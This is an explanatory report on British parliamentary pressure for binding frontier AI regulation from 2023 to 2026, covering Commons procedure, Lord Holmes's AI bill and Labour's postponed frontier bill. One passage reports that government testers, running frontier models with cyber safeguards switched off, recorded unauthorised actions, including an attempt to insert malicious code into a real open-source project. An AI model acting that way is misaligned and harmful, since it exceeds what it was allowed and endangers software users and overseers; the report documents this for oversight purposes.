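# Cross-party parliamentary pressure for binding frontier AI regulation in Britain, 2023–2026

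## How MPs and peers can press for a law, and what Britain had in place of one

Since 2023, MPs and peers from several British parties have pressed for binding regulation of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a small number of companies build. Binding regulation means duties that Parliament writes into law and a regulator or court can enforce, unlike promises that companies may drop. The effort began in the autumn of 2023, when Rishi Sunak's Conservative government hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and continued after Labour took office in July 2024. By the end of 2026, its supporters had used almost every tool that Parliament offers to members who are not ministers, but no government had introduced a bill on frontier AI.

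Part of the explanation is that backbenchers, the MPs who hold no government or party post, have very little power to make law on any subject.

### Who controls the timetable

A bill has to pass several stages in each House, and in the Commons the government controls nearly all the time available for them. The House's standing orders provide that "Government business shall have precedence at every sitting". The main exception for bills from members who are not ministers is 13 Fridays a session, or about 65 hours, according to the Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills* (2019). Ministers can offer more time but rarely do.

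A government with a majority also wins votes in the Commons as long as its own MPs follow the party line, and both Sunak's government and the Labour governments after it had majorities. Such a government can block a backbench proposal by giving it no date for debate, without having to argue or vote against it. The Institute for Government's *Private members' bills* records one recent exception, in 2019, when MPs twice voted to give backbench bills priority on days normally reserved for government business and passed two acts against a no-deal Brexit. This required a government without a majority and a revolt over Brexit, then the biggest issue in British politics.

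### Bills from outside the government

A private member's bill is a bill from an MP or peer who is not a minister. The most useful kind is a ballot bill. At the start of each session the Commons holds a lottery, and the 20 winners may each introduce a bill on a subject of their choice. The top seven get first pick of the Fridays set aside for these bills, so their bills will probably get a second reading, the debate on a bill's principle.

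A bill can be debated on one of these Fridays without reaching a vote, because speeches have no time limit and a few opponents can talk until business stops at 2.30pm. Supporters can end the debate only if at least 100 MPs vote to do so, and most MPs are in their constituencies on Fridays.

After 2.30pm the clerk reads out the titles of the bills lower down the list one by one, and each can advance without debate only if no MP objects. One shout of "Object" is enough to put a bill off to another Friday, when the same thing can happen again. Hansard (2025), the official record of debates, shows 28 bills in a row stopped this way on 11 July 2025, 25 of them still waiting for a second reading debate to begin. The record attributes each shout to "Hon. Members", with no names or reasons. The objection often comes from the government side, though the Institute for Government notes that government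 whips, the party managers, no longer routinely object to every undebated bill.

A ten minute rule bill is mostly a way to make a speech. Just after question time on a Tuesday or Wednesday, when the chamber is busy, one MP gets ten minutes to argue for a new law. One opponent may reply for another ten. If someone objects, the House votes on whether the MP may introduce the bill, so winning that vote doesn't mean the House approves of its contents. The bill then waits for debate on a Friday, behind the ballot bills. The Hansard Society's *What is a Ten Minute Rule Bill?* explains that the MP need not have the text printed, but an unprinted bill can go no further.

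Peers' bills have an easier start than MPs' bills. Peers seldom talk a bill out, and a minister has to reply at second reading, which puts the government's reasons on the record. But the sponsor must agree dates with the government whips and then find an MP to take the bill through the Commons, where it usually arrives late and waits behind MPs' bills.

Most private members' bills fail. According to the Hansard Society, 36 of 120 ballot bills became law in the six sessions from 2010 to 2017, compared with 4 of 408 ten minute rule bills and 3 of 246 bills that began in the Lords. The ballot figure overstates what backbenchers achieve on their own, because some of those 36 were "handout" bills, which government departments draft and give to a willing MP.

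A private member's bill to create an AI regulator would face two more obstacles. A bill that involves new public spending needs a money resolution before a committee can go through its clauses, and only the government can move one. A new regulator would need staff and a budget, so ministers could let the bill pass second reading and then block it by not moving the resolution. A private member's bill also cannot carry over into the next session. The bill to legalise assisted dying won its second reading by 330 votes to 275 and passed the Commons in June 2025. According to the Institute for Government's *What has happened to the assisted dying bill?*, peers then tabled more than 1,200 amendments, and the session ended before the Lords had finished considering it. If a bill with a Commons majority and national attention can fail this way, an AI bill without government support has little hope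 of becoming law in its own right.

A private member's bill can embarrass a government into acting. In June 2018 the Conservative MP Christopher Chope blocked one against upskirting, the practice of photographing up people's clothing without consent. Ministers then introduced their own legislation. This is the realistic route for most of these bills, and it depends on the government wanting the change, or at least fearing bad publicity.

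### Amendments, debates, reports and letters

An amendment to a government bill doesn't need its own parliamentary time, because ministers have already found time for the bill. It has to fall within the bill's subject, so backbenchers must wait for a suitable bill. For AI, the cyber security bill before Parliament in 2026 was one. In the Commons, the chair chooses which amendments to take, and the government's majority can defeat any that reach a vote. Amendments have a better chance in the Lords. Peers can generally get a debate on any amendment that is in order, and governments lose votes fairly often because no party has a majority there.

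When the Lords defeat the government on an amendment, it goes to the Commons, where MPs can accept it, reject it or propose an alternative. The text then moves between the Houses until they agree, a process known as ping-pong. This gives peers leverage, because ministers want their bill passed and each round delays it by days. The unelected Lords usually give way to the elected Commons after a few rounds. If they refuse, the Parliament Acts allow the Commons to pass most bills without their consent after a delay of about a year. Peers can therefore make ministers explain themselves and vote repeatedly, and may win a concession, but they cannot impose a law that a Commons majority is determined to reject.

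The remaining tools are weaker. In a backbench debate, MPs can do little more than get a minister to respond. Debates in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, normally end without a vote, and a motion passed in the main chamber expresses an opinion but does not change the law.

Select committees carry more weight. These small cross-party groups take evidence and publish recommendations, and by convention the government replies in writing, normally within two months, though it can refuse what they recommend. The government's own MPs often hold most of the seats, which makes a critical report harder to dismiss as the opposition's work. Seven of the eleven members of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, whose *Guardrails for growth* (2026) dealt with AI safety, were Labour MPs under a Labour government.

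A signed statement or open letter has no procedural force. Ministers do not have to answer it, and signatories do not have to vote in line with it later. Its use is political, because campaigners can cite the number of signatories and party managers can see which of their own MPs and peers have signed.

### Principles without a statute

Britain did have a policy on AI when all this began. In March 2023 Michelle Donelan, the responsible secretary of state, presented to Parliament the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper, which is a statement of government policy with no legal force. It set out five principles:

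- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress (people should be able to challenge a harmful decision and have it put right)

Existing bodies, such as the financial and communications regulators, would apply the principles within their own fields, using the powers they already had. There would be no new AI regulator. Donelan argued that early legislation would burden businesses and that fixed rules would date quickly, which is a serious argument when the technology changes every few months. Relying on existing powers also let regulators start work without waiting for Parliament.

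The department did expect to legislate eventually, when parliamentary time allowed, to give regulators a duty to have "due regard" to the principles, unless experience showed that the scheme worked without one. When ministers answered the consultation in February 2024, they again put that duty off until after a trial period, as Data Protection Report's *UK Government's response to AI White Paper consultation* (2024) noted. The department's guidance from the same month, *Implementing the UK's AI regulatory principles* (2024), described the principles as voluntary and left regulators to decide how to consider them.

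Even the postponed duty would have done little about frontier AI, because it would have bound regulators and added nothing to companies' existing obligations. Those obligations were significant, and included data protection and consumer law. But the white paper deliberately targeted the uses of AI rather than the technology, and a general-purpose model has no particular use while its developer is still training it. It was therefore unclear which sector's regulator would step in at that stage.

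### Testing by consent

Britain's closest substitute for a frontier AI law was the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. The Sunak government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it took its present name in February 2025. It looks for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that a system could escape human control. Its founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), stated that the institute was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model.

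Developers have voluntarily given AISI considerable access to their models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July 2026 that AISI was getting access before release to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The tests are also substantive. Later that month AISI ran models from Anthropic and OpenAI 122 times with the developers' cyber safeguards switched off, and recorded 19 unauthorised actions, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

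AISI cannot compel a developer to hand over a model before release or to disclose an incident. If its testers think a model is dangerous and the company disagrees, AISI cannot make the company act. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that no other British body had adequate powers to restrict or halt deployment. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, praise the institute's record but warn that its access depends on the companies' goodwill and has been under threat.

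The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, had been making a similar complaint since the week before the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, when its *Safety first?* called for statutory powers to replace the voluntary approach. The law had changed little by December 2026. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham "asked" AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation.

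### Four things called "AI regulation"

MPs and peers who say they want AI regulation have meant at least four different things by it, and a member can support one and oppose the others.

The broadest type of law sets rules for all uses of AI, from a bank's lending software to an employer's filter for job applications. Lord Holmes of Richmond's private member's bill was of this type. It would have created a central AI Authority and required businesses that develop, deploy or use AI to have a responsible officer, according to Wiggin's *Private members’ bill to regulate AI receives second reading*. Such a law applies to thousands of firms, most of which will never train their own model.

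Duties on frontier developers would apply to a handful of companies and concern the models themselves. A developer might have to allow outside testing, report incidents or prove a safety claim before release. The select committee asked for roughly this in November 2026. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists the powers the committee wanted for a new regulator, separate from AISI, including powers to pause high-risk training and to prohibit a deployment.

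The emergency shutdown powers that some members tried to add to the cyber security bill would let the authorities order systems to be turned off in a crisis. Developers would have to do almost nothing until the powers were used, so a country could have them and still have no right to inspect a model beforehand. The committee's regulator could also suspend a service, but as part of routine supervision.

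A ban on superintelligence would forbid anyone to build a certain kind of system, however carefully they went about it. Superintelligence usually means hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at most cognitive tasks, though the Sobel bill of 2026 defines it by its capacity to defeat human authorities. The definition matters a great deal because a court would have to apply it to something that does not yet exist. As the committee pointed out, most of the leading developers also have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could gain some leverage over foreign companies by making testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a British ban on building superintelligence would give it much less leverage over a laboratory in California.

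## Lord Holmes's first bill and the Sunak government's refusal, 2023 to May 2024

*The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), an interim report by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called on the Conservative government to include "a tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the next King's Speech, the government's list of planned bills for the coming session. The report was published on 31 August, two months before the Bletchley summit. The committee had six Conservative members, four from Labour and one from the Scottish National Party.

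The MPs' case was largely about timing. They thought the white paper's approach was already in danger of falling behind the technology, and that if Britain waited, EU or US rules could become the default. A general election was due by January 2025, so the session starting in November 2023 would probably be the last before it. The MPs warned that time was running out to bring in a law before 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs say UK at real risk of falling behind on AI regulation*.

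The MPs did not want ministers to abandon the white paper. They thought it sensible to start with existing regulators, and asked for a gap analysis to check whether any lacked the staff or powers to apply the five principles. They also listed twelve challenges for AI policy, including bias, copyright and the possibility that AI threatens human life. They presented two views of that threat. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's AI taskforce, had written that "God-like AI" might destroy the human race, while Joelle Pineau of Meta thought such talk crowded out every other discussion. The MPs did not say who was right, but they wanted government policy to address all twelve challenges.

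Sunak had already told the Liaison Committee, which is made up of select committee chairs, on 4 July 2023 that the government could "probably do lots of this without legislation". He said it was too early to know which safeguards to put in place, and that the first stage was to get access to the models and evaluate them. The AI Safety Institute later did roughly that. This order makes some sense, because a legal duty to pass a safety test achieves little until a good test exists. But Sunak gave the committee no indication of when the first stage would end.

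Sunak's public warnings about AI were much stronger than his plans for regulating it. In a Lords debate in March 2024, reproduced from Hansard in Parallel Parliament's *All 4 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 22nd Mar 2024* (2024), the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax of Cameron recalled Sunak telling the public just before Bletchley that AI could pose an extinction risk. Another Conservative, Lord Young of Cookham, quoted the goal Sunak had stated in the same month as that warning, "a more international approach to safety". The summit produced a declaration and voluntary commitments. LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, noted that the King's Speech a few days later contained no AI bill.

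### The bill, clause by clause

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative backbench peer, introduced his own bill on 22 November 2023. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* has nine clauses and fills about five pages. Very little of it would have bound companies directly. The main clauses would have required the Secretary of State to make regulations, the detailed rules that ministers write under an act. The act would have come into force on the day it passed, but it set no deadline for the regulations, so companies might have waited years to learn what they had to do.

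Clause 1 would have created the AI Authority and given it eleven functions. The white paper had listed six "central functions" for a team inside government, such as monitoring risks across the economy and supporting trials of new products. Holmes copied all six, some nearly word for word, and added others, including making sure that existing regulators took account of AI and that their approaches matched, coordinating a review of product safety, privacy and consumer law, and accrediting independent auditors. The bill gave the Authority no express power to investigate a company, demand access to a model or take a product off the market.

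Clause 2 set out principles to which the Authority "must have regard", starting with the five from the white paper. Holmes added that businesses should be open about their use of AI and test it thoroughly, and that AI should not discriminate unlawfully or, as far as reasonably practicable, carry over discrimination from the data it uses. Any burden on a business had to be proportionate to the benefits. The principles were instructions to the Authority, so clause 2 would not have made it unlawful for a company to go against one, for example by testing its system badly.

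**Clause 3** dealt with regulatory sandboxes, schemes in which firms test new products on a small number of real consumers under a regulator's supervision. Holmes took the idea from financial services, where Britain started a sandbox in 2016. Sandboxes help firms bring products to market safely, but they have little to do with testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

Clause 4 would have required any business that "develops, deploys or uses AI" to have an AI officer. The officer would have had to ensure that the business used AI safely, ethically and without discrimination, and that its data was unbiased as far as reasonably practicable. The clause would also have amended the Companies Act to require stock market companies to describe their use of AI and name the officer in their annual strategic reports.

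Clause 5 was the most demanding. Anyone involved in training AI would have had to give the Authority a record of all the third-party data and intellectual property they used, and assure it that they had informed consent to do so. Anyone supplying a product or service involving AI would have had to give customers "clear and unambiguous health warnings", labels and a chance to refuse in advance. Every business developing, deploying or using AI would have had to let accredited auditors examine its systems. The drafting was somewhat muddled, since the duties on suppliers and users appeared in a list that began with "any person involved in training AI must". Ministers could also have weakened the consent rule considerably by deciding that a person who had not opted out had consented.

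Clause 6 would have required the Authority to run a long-term programme of public engagement and to consult people on how to do it. Holmes called this probably the most important clause in the bill, because he thought people would not trust AI unless they had some say in it.

The remaining clauses defined AI and set out how regulations would work. Regulations could have created offences and imposed fines, but only with the approval of both Houses. The act would have covered the whole United Kingdom, and ministers would have had to lay any regulations that applied in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland before the devolved legislature there.

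### No special rules for frontier models

Holmes told peers that he had defined AI "deliberately broadly". His definition covered software that takes in data, processes it in a way designed to approximate cognitive abilities, and makes recommendations, predictions or decisions. It also named generative AI and large language models. The definition would have covered both a florist's chatbot and a frontier laboratory's newest model, and the bill did not distinguish between them by computing power, capability or risk.

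Frontier developers would therefore have had the same duties as everyone else who trained or sold AI. Some of these duties would have been hardest for them to meet, because a company that trains on much of the internet would struggle to list every source, let alone show consent for each. The audits might also have been useful for safety, but the bill did not specify what auditors should look for or require anyone to act on a bad result. No clause required a developer to test for dangerous capabilities, report an incident or get permission before release.

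Holmes called the Bletchley summit a success and said that it had "understandably" focused on safety. He deliberately focused his bill on something else because he wanted Parliament to deal with AI that was already affecting people's lives, often without their knowledge. His examples were a job application, a loan and a liver transplant. The bill did little to address the risk of losing control of a future system.

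### A worked example: hiring with AI

For example, a supermarket chain might use software from a British vendor to shortlist job applicants. The vendor might have built it by further training an American laboratory's large language model on old CVs and records of whom employers had hired.

The supermarket "uses" AI, so it would have needed an AI officer. The head of personnel could have filled the post, since Holmes said an existing employee could take it on. If past managers had mostly hired men for warehouse jobs, software trained on their decisions might rank men higher. The officer would have had to check for this, perhaps by comparing how often men and women with similar experience reached the shortlist, and then either get the vendor to correct it or stop using the tool. The supermarket would also have had to admit accredited auditors and, if its shares traded on a stock exchange, describe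 all this in its annual report.

The vendor would have needed its own officer. It would also have had to give the Authority a record of the CVs and other outside material in its training data, assure the Authority that this material was used with informed consent, and warn customers that the product involved AI.

But the vendor's customer is the supermarket, and a job applicant isn't obviously anyone's customer. Clause 5 therefore might not have entitled applicants to a warning, although Holmes said in his speech that anybody subject to a product or service involving AI would see a label. Rejected applicants would also have gained no new right to an explanation or an appeal, though Holmes asked peers where a person could go after an unfair AI shortlisting decision. At most, his bill offered a principle that people should be able to contest decisions, and an Authority that would look for gaps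 in regulation but leave someone else to write the rules to fill them.

The bill would have required an American laboratory to give the Authority a record of its training data, but it did not set out how a British minister would enforce this against a company in California.

### The second reading

Peers debated the bill on Friday 22 March 2024. Of the twenty who spoke, including Holmes and the minister, only Conservatives opposed the bill or its central idea.

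| Group | Speakers | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Holmes, Young, Fairfax, Kirkhope, Moyo | For the bill, though Moyo wanted more weight on investment |
| Conservative | Stowell, Vaizey, Ranger | Against a new AI authority, or doubtful about one |
| Conservative minister | Camrose | Against the bill |
| Labour | Chandos, Davies, Twycross | For the bill or its aims |
| Liberal Democrat | Clement-Jones | For the bill as a first step |
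| Ulster Unionist | Empey | For it, provided the government took it over and refined it |
| Crossbench | Thomas, Kidron, Freyberg, Erroll, Finlay | For the bill |
| Bishops | Bishop of Worcester | For its aims |

Hansard gives Baroness Moyo as a Conservative, while UK Parliament's list of speakers has her as non-affiliated.

Many supporters backed the bill for reasons unconnected with frontier AI. Lord Freyberg, a crossbencher with a background in the visual arts, spoke entirely about artists whose work had been used to train image generators without permission or payment. He cited a survey by the copyright society DACS in which 74% of respondents were worried about this. Baroness Finlay, another crossbencher, talked about diagnostic apps whose reliability nobody had established. Lord Young had searched the government's papers for a list of Britain's regulators and their remits but never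 found one. In education alone he counted a department and three other bodies, and it was unclear who was overseeing the AI tools reaching schools. He wanted the gap analysis to survive even if the rest of the bill failed.

The Bishop of Worcester criticised voluntary promises most directly. He said the big technology companies had put profit ahead of their users' safety "time and again", so the white paper's principles needed legal powers and fines behind them. Baroness Kidron quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's description of the government's approach as "all eyes, no hands", meaning that the state could watch for dangers but do little about them.

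Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a crossbencher and former Lord Chief Justice, supported the bill because he thought British regulation had become too complicated to work. He wanted a few simple standards, with industry regulating itself under an independent body and the courts. The bill's Conservative critics might have liked his reasoning. His preference for self-regulation is hard to reconcile with the bishop's call for financial penalties, but the bill left so much to later regulations that both men could see their preferred system in it.

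Lord Clement-Jones, for the Liberal Democrats, backed the bill's central authority, AI officers, sandboxes, and duties on training data and labelling. He called the bill "a really good start" but also wanted risk-based rules that applied across the economy to both developers and users of AI, with extra rules in fields such as finance. Baroness Twycross, speaking for Labour, regretted that the white paper had proposed no new regulator and called voluntary measures for general-purpose AI inadequate, according to the extract in Church in Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2024).

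### Who talked about catastrophe

Fairfax gave the fullest warning. He quoted a statement that leading Western and Chinese scientists had issued after meeting in Beijing the week before. It called for governments to register models and training runs above set thresholds of computing power or capability. He listed extinction, bioterrorism and the use of AI in nuclear forces among the risks, and said that Britain needed a dedicated and "very well-funded" regulator. Holmes's bill proposed much less and did not include the registration scheme. Fairfax admitted that the bill could probably be improved, but backed it because it was the only AI bill available.

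Fairfax also suggested reasons for the government's delay. He told peers there was "a strong suspicion in some quarters" that Sunak had succumbed to regulatory capture, in which the people supposed to control an industry come to serve it. Others thought ministers did not want to upset the companies while the AI Safety Institute was negotiating access to their models. Fairfax had no direct evidence for either explanation, though the second at least fits the fact that the institute had no power to insist on access.

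Kidron mentioned deliberate pandemics and autonomous weapons. She had recently hosted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton in Parliament, and said that the timescales he gave left "no time to wait". Lord Empey asked what would happen if hackers used AI to get into weapons systems, and the Earl of Erroll distinguished today's language models from a future general intelligence that might try to control people. Most other speakers focused on present harms or mentioned extinction only to complain that Sunak had warned about it and then done nothing.

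Baroness Stowell of Beeston chaired the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which had published a report on large language models the month before. She told peers that "existential sci-fi scenarios" had narrowed the discussion of safety. She could not support the bill because she disagreed with having an AI authority, but she wanted "proper safety tests for the riskiest models", a frontier AI measure that the bill did not require.

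### The government's reply

In March 2024 Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, defended the government's refusal to legislate, though he later signed ControlAI's statement calling for binding regulation. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024), he said the white paper let regulators act at once within their existing powers. The government was spending £10 million on regulators' AI skills and had asked the main regulators to publish their plans by 30 April. A central team in his department was already looking for risks and gaps, so he saw no need to create a new statutory body. The government still planned to introduce a legal duty on regulators later.

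He conceded more on frontier AI. He repeated the government's view that every country would need legislation once people better understood the risks from the most capable systems. Officials were exploring binding measures for the developers of those systems, and he promised an update later in the year. But he objected to acting now, arguing that a law passed too soon could fail to address the real risks, impose needless costs or go out of date quickly.

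The government was therefore more open to a law on frontier developers than to the general law Holmes had proposed, though neither side made much of this in the debate. Camrose might have found a narrower bill harder to reject. He could still have told peers that it was too early, as he did about AI officers "even for these most capable systems".

### Testing the objections

Lord Ranger of Northwood doubted that one authority could oversee other regulators, monitor risk across the economy and promote innovation unless it had vast resources. Lord Vaizey of Didcot wanted ministers to sort out the existing tangle of AI institutes and regulators first. Holmes answered that his Authority would look across the regulators without replacing them, and that its scope would not be much bigger than that of the team the government was already planning. The bill's text supports him on this, since many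 of the Authority's functions came from the white paper.

The bishop argued that even if the job was nearly the same, a statute would make a voluntary scheme compulsory. An authority outside the department could also have criticised ministers more freely, but its independence would have been fragile because Clause 1 allowed the Secretary of State to abolish it by regulations, after consultation and with a vote in each House. Holmes never really dealt with Ranger's point about resources, because the bill gave the Authority no budget.

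Holmes answered the objection that it was too soon to act by asking, "If not now, when?" He challenged the government to say what it would know in a year about consumer rights, copyright or labelling that it didn't already know. This is a good reply for the uses of AI he had in mind, because people had understood the danger of biased hiring software, for example, for years. He added in his closing speech (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] Debate* (2023)) that rules based on principles could adapt as the technology changed. Ministers would have written the details in regulations, which they could have updated without a new act, but Parliament would have been voting for duties whose exact content it had not seen.

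Camrose said that no technology for labelling and identifying AI had yet proved workable at scale. That is a problem for anyone trying to spot a fake video online, but it matters less for Clause 5, which mainly required suppliers to tell customers that a product involved AI. A company can do that with a line of text. Ranger had a better criticism of the clause: compulsory "health warnings" would teach people to fear ordinary products.

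Camrose had a stronger case on frontier models, where even specialists disagreed about which tests worked. Fairfax and Kidron would have replied that uncertainty about a potentially catastrophic risk is a reason to regulate it early. The Holmes bill was poorly suited to that argument because it would have kept the testing of frontier models voluntary.

Camrose warned that compulsory AI officers could be too great a burden for the risk posed by most uses of AI. Moyo feared that a cautious Authority would put off investors, and Stowell feared that heavy rules would protect the biggest companies, which can most easily afford to comply. Holmes replied that a start-up would not need one person solely for the role and that the proportionality principle would prevent excessive demands.

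This is the strongest objection to the bill as he wrote it. Clause 4 applied to "any business" that used AI, with no exemption for small ones. The definition was so broad that a café using AI software to plan its staff rota would have needed an officer and would have had to open its systems to auditors. The proportionality principle would have guided the Authority, but the Secretary of State would have written the rules, needing only to consult the Authority first. A sensible minister might have kept the duties light for small firms, but a few words exempting them, or limiting the duty to riskier uses, would have protected them better.

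On 24 April Holmes told the House that nobody had put down an amendment or asked to speak in committee, and peers agreed to skip the stage at which they would have gone through the clauses. This is common for private members' bills in the Lords. As a result, the bill went forward with the drafting error still in it and without protection for job applicants or any frontier provisions.

### Third reading and the election

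The bill had its third reading on 10 May 2024. Holmes thanked the Labour and Liberal Democrat front benches for supporting "all the principles set out in the Bill". Lord Leong, now back at work, said that Labour supported and welcomed "the principles behind the Bill". Neither he nor Twycross promised to enact the text or to set up the AI Authority.

Leong warned that the most powerful models could damage elections or make it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons. He told peers that Labour in office "would urgently introduce binding regulation" and would also set up an office for regulatory innovation to speed up decisions. He made this front-bench promise less than two months before Labour took power, but he did not say who would have to do what, or by when.

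Camrose told the House that the government did "not support the Bill", according to the record on Parallel Parliament, but he did not rule out a future law. Empey complained, as he had in March, that Sunak had promised to lead the world and that Britain was now losing momentum to the European Union. Camrose disagreed. He pointed to the AI summit that Britain was about to co-host with South Korea, and said it was better to wait for the right moment and legislate against specific risks than to pass "blanket legislation".

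The Lords passed the bill without a vote and sent it to the Commons. It made no progress there before Sunak called a general election on 22 May, and it fell when the parliamentary session ended on 24 May. Parliament's entry for the bill, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024), still listed the Lords as the bill's current House when it was last updated on 29 May. Holmes reintroduced the bill on 4 March 2025, according to Kennedys' *The Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*.

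## Labour's promise of a frontier AI bill and its postponement, July 2024 to 2025

Labour won the general election of 4 July 2024 with a firmer promise on frontier AI than any the Conservatives had made. In its manifesto, *Change* (2024), the party promised to make AI safe by "introducing binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in Computer Weekly). In the same sentence, it promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes.

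The pledge was much narrower than Lord Holmes's bill, which would have reached every business that used AI. It would have placed new duties on companies like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but not on a café that used software to plan its rota. Labour did not specify in the pledge what those duties were, who would enforce them or when they would start.

In the King's Speech on 17 July, the government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place "requirements" on developers of the most powerful models. "Seek to establish" replaced the earlier "introducing", and "requirements" replaced "binding regulation". *The King's Speech 2024* (Prime Minister's Office, 2024), the official text, gives the titles of planned bills in square brackets, including the bill to create a football regulator. The AI pledge comes directly after the Employment Rights Bill and has no title.

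Euronews (2024) reported that commentators had widely predicted a bill like the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI across the economy. A bill named in the King's Speech normally gets parliamentary time in that session, but on AI ministers had committed only to trying to legislate.

Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, said on 26 July that the government remained committed to AI legislation. PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill* (2025) quoted the statement to his successor more than a year later. That month Kyle also asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped organise the Bletchley summit, to write a plan for using AI to increase economic growth.

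### What ministers said the bill would do

Ministers never published a draft, so the best guide to the bill is what they told companies, peers and MPs in the second half of 2024.

The central idea dated from Kyle's time in opposition. *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, by Edwards and Bond, reports that in February 2024 he promised to replace the voluntary testing agreement with a statutory code. Under that agreement, made at Bletchley, companies said they would let governments test their frontier models before release. Jackson (2025), in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, puts the number of companies at nine, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

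Computing reported that at the end of July Kyle assured technology firms the legislation would not become a "Christmas tree bill", meaning one to which MPs and peers add all sorts of provisions of their own. A short bill about a few developers would have given them little room to do that.

On 6 November, the day after Donald Trump won the American presidential election, Kyle told a Financial Times conference that a law would make the voluntary agreement binding on the leading developers within the next year. He said the existing agreement was "working, it's a good code". The bill would also take AISI out of his department and make it an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day.

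Reports of the deadline differed. According to Tech Monitor, Kyle promised a bill in the current parliamentary session, but the newspaper's own report, reposted in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*, said "the current parliament". A session usually lasts about a year, while this parliament could run until 2029.

Lord Vallance of Balham, the science minister, described the bill to peers on 21 November, in the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). The bill would apply to a small number of developers and concentrate on "those systems that are coming tomorrow, not the ones we have today". Existing regulators would continue to handle AI in their own fields, such as medical devices and nuclear power. Peers had asked whether this was closer to the American or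 the European approach, and Vallance said the American. He promised an "extensive consultation" as part of the bill.

Asked about mandatory safety testing, Vallance said that the voluntary model made big companies want to come to the institute and was "the correct one". That answer is hard to reconcile with Kyle's speech a fortnight earlier.

Kyle gave his fullest account on 3 December to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. "I am not changing the voluntary code itself", he said, but "merely putting it on to a statutory footing" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2024). He later had the transcript clarified to say that "the voluntary code" meant the commitments companies had made at the AI safety summits. He doubted that any politician could go on television and justify leaving such a powerful technology to a voluntary code among companies.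 He said Parliament would also write AISI's long-term objectives into law, so that no minister, himself included, could play games with it.

Hersey (2024), in *UK’s AI safety code won’t be stricter when made law*, reported this as good news for developers, who would face no tougher safety-testing conditions than they had already accepted.

The effect of such a law would have depended on which commitments it included. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies had promised to publish the level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. If courts could have enforced that promise, they would have had real power over developers, although each company would still have chosen its own threshold. The testing agreement was weaker, and a law that copied it unchanged would have left the final decision on release with the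 company.

Testing might not have become compulsory. In January 2025 the government told the Commons committee that a statutory footing would strengthen AISI's "voluntary collaboration role" with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Developers could still refuse testing if AISI's role stayed voluntary after it became a statutory body. In 2026 Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before release, Mondaq reported that September. The bill Kyle described in November 2024 might have prevented this, but a statutory AISI with a voluntary role could not have.

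### From a bill to a consultation

Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan came out on 13 January 2025, and the government replied the same day. The reply, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), opens with Keir Starmer, the prime minister, calling AI "the defining opportunity of our generation". SCL's *UK Government issues response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan* reported that the department would consult on proposed legislation to give companies certainty, and that it still meant to make AISI a statutory body. A&O Shearman's *Government announces new AI Opportunities Action Plan* gave spring 2025 as the date for the consultation.

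Vallance had already promised a consultation, and in its January reply to the Commons committee the government agreed that Britain needed AI-specific legislation and said it would consult "shortly". A consultation takes weeks or months, and ministers then have to read the responses and settle the policy before anyone can finish drafting the bill. Although nobody had announced a delay, Kyle's deadline of a law within a year was already looking difficult to meet.

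By 10 February ministers had dropped the word "shortly". Vallance told peers that they were "continuing to refine the proposals" and would engage extensively "in due course" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). His reason was that the approach had to be "future-proofed" against a fast-moving technology. Viscount Camrose had given much the same reason for the Conservatives a year earlier, though he had not promised a bill.

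### Paris and the institute's new name

An international AI summit was under way in Paris when Vallance spoke. About 60 national governments signed its closing declaration, but Britain and the United States did not. According to Law Gazette, a British government spokesperson said the declaration lacked enough "practical clarity on global governance" and did not address harder questions about national security. The United States gave no reason, though Vice President JD Vance attacked "excessive regulation" in his summit speech.

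On the official account, Britain refused to sign the declaration because it was too vague, whereas Vance complained about too many rules. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* still treated the refusal as part of a British turn towards Washington. The refusal is weak evidence about the frontier bill, because the declaration was not binding and the government could have passed or dropped the bill whether or not it signed.

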